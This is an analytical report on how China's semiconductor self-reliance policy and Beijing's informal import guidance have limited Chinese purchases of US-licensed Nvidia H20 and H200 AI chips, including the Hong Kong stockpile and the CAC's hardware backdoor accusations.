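# How China's semiconductor self-reliance policy limits what access to Western AI chips can buy

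## What is being offered, and whose permission does a chip need to reach China?

China's semiconductor self-reliance policy, which dates in its present form from 2014, is a state programme to replace foreign chips, and the foreign tools and software behind them, with Chinese ones. In 2018 the United States began tightening controls on sales of chip technology to China, and since October 2022 it has tried to keep China from getting the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) processors. Most of those processors come from Nvidia, a Californian chip designer, and Chinese AI companies want them badly enough that American officials came to see access as something they could bargain with. In 2025 the Trump administration reopened sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, and then agreed to allow sales of the far stronger H200.

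Few H200s have reached mainland China. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). What the United States can get from the Chinese government by offering chips depends a good deal on why Beijing is withholding approval and how firmly it holds to that decision.

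### Offers and threats

A chip-access inducement is an offer to relax export controls on chips in return for something the other government would not otherwise do, such as easing its own trade restrictions or accepting limits on AI. The offer promises to leave the other government better off if it agrees, and the government making the offer must then relax the controls. A threat to leave the other side worse off if it refuses, by contrast, does not have to be carried out when it works. An inducement also depends on how much the recipient values the chips, so a government that would rather its companies did without them loses little by refusing.

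Whether easing an export control counts as a concession depends on which earlier policy it is compared with. In May 2025 Washington told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for US legislators. An American negotiator could call that a concession, but a Chinese negotiator could reply that it only reversed a restriction imposed in May. The H200 offer is more clearly a concession, because Washington had barred the chip's export to China until then.

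Negotiating over export controls is a break from past US practice. The Congressional Research Service cites some former US officials who told reporters in 2025 that the US had until then rejected Chinese attempts to bargain over national security decisions in this way.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do an enormous number of simple calculations at the same time. An ordinary processor handles varied tasks a few at a time, but AI models are essentially very large tables of numbers that a computer must multiply together over and over. The chips are hard to make. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that each has billions of tiny transistors, that only a few companies can manufacture them, and that they depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a scarce type of memory built in stacked layers.

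Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training creates a model by running through huge quantities of data and gradually adjusting the model's numbers to improve its output. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The chips exchange results as they work, so the speed of the links between them matters as much as the speed of each chip. Inference is running the finished model for users. The numbers no longer change, and operators can divide the work among smaller groups of chips. How fast a chip can read from its memory often limits performance.

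A chip can therefore be poor at one job and good at the other. The H20 is a cut-down version of an earlier Nvidia chip, the H100, with fewer computing cores but fast memory, which suits it to inference. The H200 is useful for training, and it is more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from the Berlin-based China institute MERICS. Chinese officials make the same distinction between the two jobs, according to a July 2026 report in the technology publication The Information. It said officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted Chinese processors to take priority for inference.

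### The American permission

The first permission is a US export licence, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses. *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022, later updated) dates the two main rounds of controls to 7 October 2022 and 17 October 2023.

In 2022, BIS controlled Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. (The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.) BIS closed this loophole in its second round of controls, in 2023, by also considering a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia responded with the H20 in November 2023.

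That chip stayed legal for about a year and a half. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors. In July the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said deliveries would resume after an agreement with the Trump administration (Caixin Global, 2025). The US government approved the sales in August, on terms that gave it 15% of the proceeds.

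The H200 followed a similar path, but more slowly. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025 and announced on 8 December that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) confirms the December date and presents the rule of 13 January 2026 as a follow-up to the announcement. The offer did not include Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia data-centre chips after the H200.

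Under its old policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began from a presumption of denial, meaning that it expected to refuse licenses. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and provides only for case-by-case review of chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. An exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Chinese buyers have to screen their own customers, including anyone who uses the chips remotely.

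The rule also routes the chips through the United States. The chipmaker TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, but the case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. When the chips arrive in the United States, an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. It collects the money on import because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. These restrictions had already raised questions about the 15% arrangement for the H20. Sources told Reuters that the stop in the United States made Chinese officials uneasy about tampering.

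By mid-May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, three people told Reuters, whose report Aaj News ran as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). A House of Representatives committee has since released BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, that broadly confirm this. They show licences for more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had applied for. The licences included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the tables mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped."

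### The Chinese permission

The second permission is import approval from the Chinese government. It is harder to describe than the American one because reporters have had to piece it together, mostly from anonymous sources. It can take the form of informal guidance, meaning unpublished instructions from regulators to companies. In January 2026 Huang said that Nvidia was treating purchase orders from Chinese customers as the sign of approval and did not expect a formal announcement (RTÉ, *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*). By August the process was somewhat more formal. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s entered under such licences and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

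Chinese approval can also come in stages. In January, by MERICS's account, Beijing approved Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order some 400,000 H200s, but in mid-May nobody had received one. US actions may also have contributed to the delay. MERICS mentions reports of extra American security reviews holding up exports, and one of Reuters' sources said that Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, a shift partly triggered by changes on the American side. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, blamed the Chinese government alone, telling senators in April that it had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted their investment to stay with domestic industry. That may well be right, but Lutnick had an interest in saying so.

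The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip that reaches the city lawfully has already passed the American check. But Hong Kong is separate from the mainland for customs purposes, and a chip stuck there still lacks the Chinese clearance it needs to cross.

The figure of 600,000 should still be treated with some caution. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Mainland prices in late 2025 were a little under $40,000 per H200, including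 the server. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 125,000 chips. The rest of the 600,000 may have come through middlemen or still be with them unsold, or the two sources may have overestimated. In any of these cases, there would still be far more chips outside the mainland than the roughly 10,000 that several large internet companies had each brought in.

Even with both governments' permission, chips reach China only if the seller chooses to ship them. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped sending these chips to China and had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason, so the halt is not evidence about either government.

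### Who decides in Beijing

Several Chinese government bodies influence chip purchases. Press reports most often name three as steering what companies buy: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the electronics industry; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which does the state's economic planning; and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. Reuters asked the MIIT and NDRC about the stalled H200s in May and again in November, but neither replied. The CAC is involved on security grounds, and summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged risks in the H20. Customs officers enforce the resulting decisions at the border. Above all these bodies is the State Council, China's cabinet, which by May 2026 had issued two regulations on supply-chain security that set off a government-wide search for foreign dependencies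 in critical technology, according to one of Reuters' sources.

The Ministry of Commerce and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) are more involved in pressuring foreign companies and governments. In September 2025, the commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, a simpler kind of semiconductor. SAMR enforces competition law, and its record with Nvidia suggests that China does not simply want foreign chips gone. When SAMR approved Nvidia's takeover of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required, among other conditions, that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. In September 2025, it announced that Nvidia had broken the terms.

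The Congressional Research Service reads that announcement as an attempt to press Nvidia into supplying better chips. It could equally have been retaliation for American controls or a warning to Chinese buyers, since the timing fits all three explanations. The 2020 condition is easier to interpret. Chinese regulators wanted an assured supply of Nvidia processors, which is compatible with wanting to decide for themselves later how many to let in.

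### Where the self-reliance policy came from

In 2014 the Chinese government issued a national semiconductor policy that aimed to make China's industry world-leading in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The same year it set up a state investment fund for chips, the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second round followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a goal of 70% domestic content in core components and materials by 2025.

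China's push for semiconductor self-reliance began before the United States turned to broad chip controls, but American actions made it more urgent. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred US companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had halted its main operations. Trump, who presented a reprieve partly as a favour to Xi, lifted the ban that July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its management. The episode showed Chinese officials that Washington could shut down a large company by cutting off its parts, and that an American president could reverse the decision at his own discretion.

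Huawei, a much bigger telecoms and electronics company, got no such reprieve. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars American firms from selling controlled goods to listed foreign organisations without a licence. A year later BIS extended the controls to any firm, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. As a result, Huawei could no longer have TSMC make the chips it designed. Huawei has since become the main domestic alternative to Nvidia, with its Ascend AI accelerators.

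Official language hardened over the same years. China's five-year plans set priorities for ministries, state investment and local governments. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that both the thirteenth and fourteenth plans, which covered 2016 to 2025, treat technological self-reliance as a national priority. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China should concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software and build AI systems on hardware and software under its own control. The party's proposals for the current plan (2026 to 2030) call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies.

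Chinese officials rarely describe the self-reliance policy as closing China to foreign technology. When reporters asked in January 2026 about an order to stop buying H200s, the embassy spokesman in Washington, Liu Pengyu, said China was committed to "basing its national development on its own strengths" and was also willing to cooperate with all parties to keep supply chains stable. At a conference that year Xi called for "openness, cooperation and sharing" in AI. Trade figures give some support to this talk of cooperation. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014, the year the policy began, to $6.8 billion in 2021.

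People in Washington disagree about what this history implies for the controls. One camp argues that the controls pushed China into making its own chips, and that selling more would therefore keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. The other expects sales to help China catch up by filling gaps that its own industry cannot yet fill. China's policy is older than the controls and would probably outlast them, which is evidence against the strong form of the first view. A weaker form could still be true, in which each cut-off made Beijing more willing to accept the drawbacks of doing without American supplies. The equipment figures also suggest that a chipmaking machine adds to what China can later produce for itself, while a finished accelerator competes for customers with the Chinese products the policy is meant to create.

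## How have Chinese authorities held back purchases that Washington allowed?

Chinese regulators have held back purchases mostly without publishing orders. They have called companies to meetings, questioned them about their purchases, told them to stop testing a chip and left applications pending. Most reports of these steps rely on anonymous sources. The evidence for a step is stronger when several outlets found their own sources, or when someone speaking on the record, usually at Nvidia or in the US government, later described effects consistent with it.

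### The H20

The first reported step came in September 2024, when the H20 was the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that several regulators, including the MIIT, had been discouraging companies from buying it and encouraging them to use Chinese chips. This informal guidance, called window guidance in China, does not have the force of law. The sources said Beijing preferred it to a ban because it did not want to handicap its own AI start-ups or worsen relations with the United States, and that it would tolerate some foreign purchases if companies needed them.

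Any effect of the guidance on Nvidia's sales is hard to find. Nvidia reported about $17 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, up from about $10 billion the year before. Most of that year had passed before the guidance became public, so the total is weak evidence by itself. But Chinese companies ordered H20s heavily in early 2025, after DeepSeek's models raised demand for computing power, so they seem to have been able to buy the chips despite the guidance.

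American rules then kept the H20 off the market from April to July 2025. When the Trump administration agreed to let it back, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that it was Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". In August the Financial Times, again citing unnamed people, reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting, and that officials at the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT had responded by looking for ways to discourage purchases.

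The story is plausible, and Lutnick's remark may well have affected the timing and tone of the policy. But it cannot explain the policy itself, because regulators had been giving the same advice ten months earlier, and the self-reliance policy is a decade older than that. The remark also strengthened the official Chinese case, since a government worried about dependence on American chips could now quote an American cabinet member saying that dependence was the goal.

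Wu and Olcott (2025) reported in *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* that by 12 August the MIIT and other regulators had asked technology companies to explain why they needed H20s instead of domestic alternatives. Bloomberg separately reported that a range of firms had received written notices discouraging use of the chip, most strongly for government or national security work. Some of the notices included a question about whether the company had found security problems in the hardware. The CAC had summoned Nvidia over the same concern two weeks earlier.

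To buy H20s, Alibaba now had to tell the ministry responsible for China's electronics industry, in writing, that Chinese chips were not good enough. Justifying an order this way was much more uncomfortable than hearing advice against it. Some companies decided that ordering was not worth the trouble, without the ministry having to refuse them.

This time sales did collapse. In late August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical issues eased. It sold about $50 million. Nvidia's then chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in November that large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. This is evidence that buyers stayed away, but it doesn't establish that the Chinese guidance was the reason. Washington had been slow to formalise its 15% share of the proceeds,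 and Chinese companies may have been hoping for a better chip.

### The RTX Pro 6000D and the customs checks

Nvidia also designed the RTX Pro 6000D for the Chinese market, keeping it within the American limits. It is a Blackwell-generation graphics processor with cheaper memory. In mid-September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. The newspaper's three unnamed sources said several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands and had begun checking the chip with Nvidia's server suppliers.

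The instruction went further than the H20 guidance. It ordered companies to stop, whereas the August notices had asked them to explain themselves, and it covered a chip about which the CAC had made no public accusation. According to the same sources, regulators had concluded that Chinese processors now matched the Nvidia products that Washington allowed. If so, the order was based on how those particular chips compared with Chinese ones, and regulators might have decided differently about a stronger chip.

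Nobody in the Chinese government confirmed the order. Jensen Huang came close to confirming it when he told reporters in London that the news was disappointing and that Nvidia could only serve a market if the country wanted it to. Beijing may have given up little by issuing the order. Reuters had reported a day earlier that big Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, which cost about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) and performed worse in tests than a banned Nvidia graphics card available on the grey market for less than half that price. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on how much companies wanted the chip, but they could both be right if some buyers had placed provisional orders to see how the tests went.

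Guidance to buyers does little to stop chips that arrive through traders, but in October the Financial Times reported that customs officers had begun strict checks of semiconductor shipments at major ports. They first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure companies were following the CAC's instructions, and then widened the search to advanced chips smuggled in violation of US export controls. The wider search in effect helped enforce those controls, though presumably for the benefit of Chinese chipmakers.

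In December, Reuters reported in *Alibaba, ByeDance Eager for H200 Chips* that Beijing had in recent months barred Chinese technology companies and government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Guidance that companies could ignore in 2024 had become close to a ban within fifteen months, though there was still no published rule for private companies.

### The H200 from December 2025 to May 2026

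Chinese officials could say with some justification that domestic chips were as good as the H20, but not that they were as good as the H200, which was about six times as powerful as the H20. Soon after Trump's announcement on 8 December, regulators called in representatives of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they would want, The Information reported.

China's handling of H200 purchases in January 2026 looks erratic from outside. In the first full week of the month, officials asked some companies to halt H200 orders, a request that reporters raised with the Chinese embassy in Washington. A week later, The Information reported that the government would approve purchases only in "special circumstances", such as university research. The instruction was vague about who else might qualify. At about the same time, three people told Reuters that customs authorities had told customs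 agents the chip was not allowed into the country. The two reports support each other because they describe instructions to different groups, the buyers and the agents who clear goods at the border.

Two weeks after that, Beijing approved imports. Three people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, and two Reuters sources said other companies had joined a queue for later rounds (TRT World, *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*, 2026). *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026) presents the decision as the end of a temporary halt. Huang was visiting China that week, though no source has said the visit influenced the decision.

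The approvals came with conditions, and the conditions seem to have mattered more than the number. One of Reuters' sources thought they were too restrictive, according to the investment site Parameter. Two days later Reuters reported that DeepSeek had also received approval and that the NDRC was still working out the terms. Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims* says that Bloomberg had expected earlier in the month that Beijing would allow purchases for commercial use with conditions, which might include also buying a certain number of Chinese chips. Nobody has published the final terms, if there were any.

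In May, more than three months later, the chips had still not arrived. That month, Kress said on the record that the H200 had not yet produced any revenue for Nvidia in China and that "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A finance chief can face legal trouble for misleading investors about this, so the statement deserves more weight than an anonymous one. It also suggests that Nvidia, which had good reason to find out what the January approvals meant, did not regard them as settled.

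### Limited approval for training

In July Chinese officials tried another approach, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could have permission to buy some H200s, The Information reported on 8 July, citing two unnamed people. Each company would have to state how many chips it needed and why. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported a day later that the South China Morning Post had its own source for the plan, and added that companies would have to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Officials had not set the total number of chips, but The Information's sources thought it might be fewer than 200,000.

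Fewer than 200,000 chips for several companies was a relaxation compared with the months of no deliveries, as most headlines reported, but it is less than half of what Beijing had reportedly approved for three companies in January. It is also a modest amount of hardware for an industry of this size. According to The Straits Times, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell processors, each more powerful than an H200.

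The purpose of the purchases had also narrowed to training. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that this was a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of chips for training advanced models while domestic makers improved their own. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon. On this reading, Beijing was importing chips only where it had no domestic substitute, and could stop once it had one.

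Some chips had already begun to ship. Quaggin interpreted US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler's 14 July testimony as marking the first deliveries since Washington approved the sales, though in trivial numbers.

The first sizeable delivery became public on 18 August, when the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies could soon expect a similar number. Many outlets repeated the story, which can make it look better supported than it was. Three people later told Reuters separately that China had let some of the chips in.

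The agency overseeing purchases also changed. In August 2025 the MIIT was asking the questions, and in September the CAC gave the order. A year later every purchase needed specific approval from the NDRC, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The NDRC is the state's economic planner, so the government's main concern may have shifted from whether a chip is safe to how many the country should import. This is a guess based on the NDRC's usual duties, and the other two agencies may still influence decisions behind the scenes.

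The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* reports that some of Nvidia's partners, including Lenovo, which builds H200s into complete servers, responded to the August approvals by telling Chinese customers they could resume orders. The customers still needed the NDRC's approval before they could take delivery.

### Who required the chips to stay in Hong Kong

American licences allowed each of the largest companies to buy far more than 10,000 chips. Beijing wanted them to keep most of those chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers' market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of the Financial Times story. Chinese regulators told companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong and use them there.

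Beijing, rather than Washington, appears to have restricted the H200s to Hong Kong. The American licences allowed use both there and on the mainland, and from an American point of view an H200 is no safer in a Hong Kong data centre than in one in Shenzhen. The restriction makes sense only for a government that wants its companies to have some extra computing power without giving up chip sales on the mainland. The August reports that Beijing imposed it all rely on a single newspaper, but Reuters later reported that chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, which supports the same conclusion.

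The Hong Kong option was less useful in practice than it sounds. The city has too few suitable data centres to run the chips in large numbers and too little spare electricity to build more quickly, according to Business Standard (2026) and The Jerusalem Post. A company that accepted the offer could own tens of thousands of H200s and be unable to run them. Chinese regulators must have known this, though they may have expected the chips to stay in Hong Kong as a reserve until they allowed them into mainland China.

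By early November, the stockpile in the city had reached about 600,000. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, three of the sources said traders had also brought small quantities to the mainland by indirect routes, but did not say how many.

The August reports put Nvidia's own inventory at about 500,000 H200s, made mostly for Chinese customers, which makes the size of the stockpile less surprising. If Nvidia or its partners moved much of that inventory to Hong Kong without selling it, the stockpile would not appear in Nvidia's revenue. That could explain why the company's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October look too small to account for the stockpile. No source says where Nvidia kept its inventory or who owns the chips in Hong Kong, so the match may be a coincidence.

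### How many chips each company could buy, and how many got in

Reports differ on how many H200s Washington allows each company to buy. Reuters put the number at 75,000 in May, and the Financial Times put it at 100,000 in August.

The licence tables that the House committee released support the lower figure, at least for May. If each of the ten or so approved companies could buy 100,000 chips, the total would be about a million, more than the 879,000 that the Commerce Department had licensed from Nvidia and AMD together by May. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the committee's summary lists 150,000 for Tencent, but that number includes chips from both makers.

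Washington may have issued more licences over the summer, or the Financial Times' sources may have rounded the figure or included AMD's chips. There is no way to tell without tables for the months after May. Whether Washington had allowed 75,000 chips or 100,000, Beijing had let in only 10,000, which is 13% of the lower figure and 10% of the higher one.

A similar calculation gives the share of physical chips that had crossed the border. Reuters' source said "several" companies had received about 10,000 each. If we assume that means five companies, 50,000 chips had entered. With another 600,000 waiting, that was about 8% of the total. The share would be about 3% if only ByteDance and Tencent had received their chips, and about 14% if ten companies had.

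Nvidia's accounts suggest that five may be too low. For 50,000 chips to bring in $2.4 billion, each would have had to sell for $48,000, well above the late-2025 mainland price, so Nvidia probably sold more than 50,000 licensed chips that quarter. But some of them may have stayed in Hong Kong, which would leave the mainland figure unchanged. The calculation also omits chips that traders brought in, and the 600,000 is an estimate from two people.

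The 50,000 chips delivered were only an eighth of the 400,000 that Beijing reportedly approved in January and about a quarter of the ceiling that officials were discussing in July. The NDRC could therefore have approved many more H200s without exceeding that ceiling. Either the applications moved slowly or officials chose to stay well below it.

### After early November

In the main change since Reuters described the stockpile, Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Asked about the halt the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun neither welcomed it nor complained about it. He said only that China had explained its position of principle on American chip exports many times, according to TMTPost's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应*.

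The foreign ministry's mild answer is weak evidence of indifference, though a government that badly wanted the chips might have protested. Ministry spokesmen often refer reporters to earlier statements, and a complaint would have invited questions about the 600,000 chips Beijing itself was keeping out. AsiaOne's coverage of the halt mentions no new Chinese decision and describes Beijing's restrictions as still in place.

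Despite Nvidia's halt, Beijing can still choose whether to allow H200 purchases, at least for now. The stockpile in Hong Kong is three times the July ceiling of 200,000 chips, so the NDRC could approve every purchase it was considering in July without Nvidia shipping another H200, provided the chips' owners are free to send them on. If Nvidia still owns some of the stockpile, its halt may keep those chips in Hong Kong too.

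### Why informal guidance suits Beijing

China has preferred to hold back chip purchases through unpublished instructions rather than a published ban or import quota. This needs some explanation, because China does publish export controls, on rare earths for example, and a list of foreign companies it considers unreliable.

Without a formal rule to repeal, officials can easily change their minds. In January 2026 they went from halting orders to allowing exceptions to approving 400,000 chips in under a month, and no ministry had to explain the reversal. This flexibility matters a lot when the right policy depends on conditions that change quickly, such as how many good chips Huawei can make or how far Chinese AI models have fallen behind American ones. Worry about falling behind American models helped bring about the August deliveries, according to The Jerusalem Post, which mentions Chinese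 companies' efforts to respond to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Guidance also lets regulators treat companies and uses differently. They can let DeepSeek buy H200s for training and refuse them to a firm that wants to run a shopping assistant. A published quota could be divided in the same way, but it would show publicly how far domestic chips fall short, which is awkward for a government that promotes them. Regulators get that figure privately by asking each company to justify its order. The MIIT and the NDRC presumably now know better than anyone which jobs Chinese chips cannot do.

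Without a published ban, Chinese diplomats can also object to Washington's restrictions while declining to discuss Beijing's. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded to the July reports by opposing the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation of technological and economic issues". China has criticised American export controls in such terms for years, and publishing its own ban on the same chips would make that criticism harder to sustain.

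International trade law may be another, smaller reason to leave the restrictions unwritten. The main treaty of the World Trade Organization generally forbids members to ban imports or limit their quantity, with an exception for national security, and requires them to publish their trade rules. Unwritten restrictions can also break the treaty. In 2015 the organization's Appellate Body ruled against Argentina over unpublished conditions that officials had imposed on importers. But the countries that complained first had to prove that the conditions existed, partly with press reports and statements from companies. The United States is unlikely to bring such a case over chips, because it defends its own export controls on security grounds.

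Informal guidance also has drawbacks for Beijing. Companies ignored it in 2024, and it seems to have worked better once regulators demanded written reasons and customs officers checked shipments. Alibaba and Tencent cannot plan a data centre around chips that may not clear the border. Guidance also helps domestic chipmakers less than a ban would, because a company deciding whether to build another AI chip factory would like to know that Nvidia will be shut out for five years, and officials can reverse informal guidance in a fortnight.

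Beijing may be relying on unpublished guidance because its ministries have not settled their disagreements, rather than as a deliberate strategy. Apart from what Bloomberg's sources said in 2024, there is almost no direct evidence about why it prefers such guidance. Disagreement would also explain the record of halts, approvals and delays. The MIIT has domestic chipmakers to look after, the CAC is concerned with security, and the NDRC also has to consider growth in the AI industry. If Beijing is holding back chips by design, a better American offer would have to change its view of what the country needs. If the ministries are divided, a modest offer at the right moment could be enough to change policy, but the next dispute could just as easily reverse the change.

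## What do the security accusations against Nvidia's chips rest on?

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let the H20 back into China, the CAC summoned Nvidia over what it called vulnerabilities and backdoors in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. If Chinese leaders believe the H20 has one, they will value an offer of Nvidia chips less, however fast the chips are. A better chip might still persuade them if they don't believe it.

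### The summons

The CAC published only a short notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates in full. In it, the CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. As support, it said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

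Chinese news outlets disagreed about what the CAC was alleging. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) took the allegation to be that the H20 itself had a backdoor. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, is more careful and mentions only allegations about Nvidia's chips. In its notice, the CAC asked about backdoors in the H20 as if they existed, but its evidence concerned what Nvidia was able to build.

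The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each of which lets regulators summon a company when they find a significant risk. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting materials. Geopolitechs points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The fine for refusing to fix a security defect was at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review was a bigger threat to Nvidia, because if the H20 failed one, operators of critical information infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, could no longer buy it.

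Nvidia denied the charge the same day and followed with a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. The statement was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing, since it criticises American "pundits and policymakers" who want such switches. Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, because the company would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, though it had a lot to lose if a Chinese laboratory took an H20 apart and proved it wrong.

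State media treated the charge as unproven but useful. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), a China Daily article, quoted Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, on what would happen "if" the chips had backdoors. Pan also said Huawei's Ascend chips might rival the H20 technically but lacked the broad compatibility of CUDA, the Nvidia programming software that most AI code runs on. Xiang Ligang, head of a telecoms industry association, expected the security concerns to speed up adoption of Chinese chips. On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, went further and called the H20 unsafe.

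In its next reported steps, the CAC instructed companies on what to buy. Press accounts of this mention neither a published finding against the H20 nor a decision to accept Nvidia's explanation.

### What the notice was pointing to in Washington

The lawmakers' proposals were real. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, was planning a bill to track chips after sale and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The CAC's claim about American experts may well have come from this report.

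Later that month, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, who typically import restricted chips into a third country such as Malaysia and send them on to China. On 23 July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also called for officials to explore location verification. The CAC issued its summons eight days later.

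Location verification usually works by timing a reply. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within about 750 kilometres, so it could be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away.

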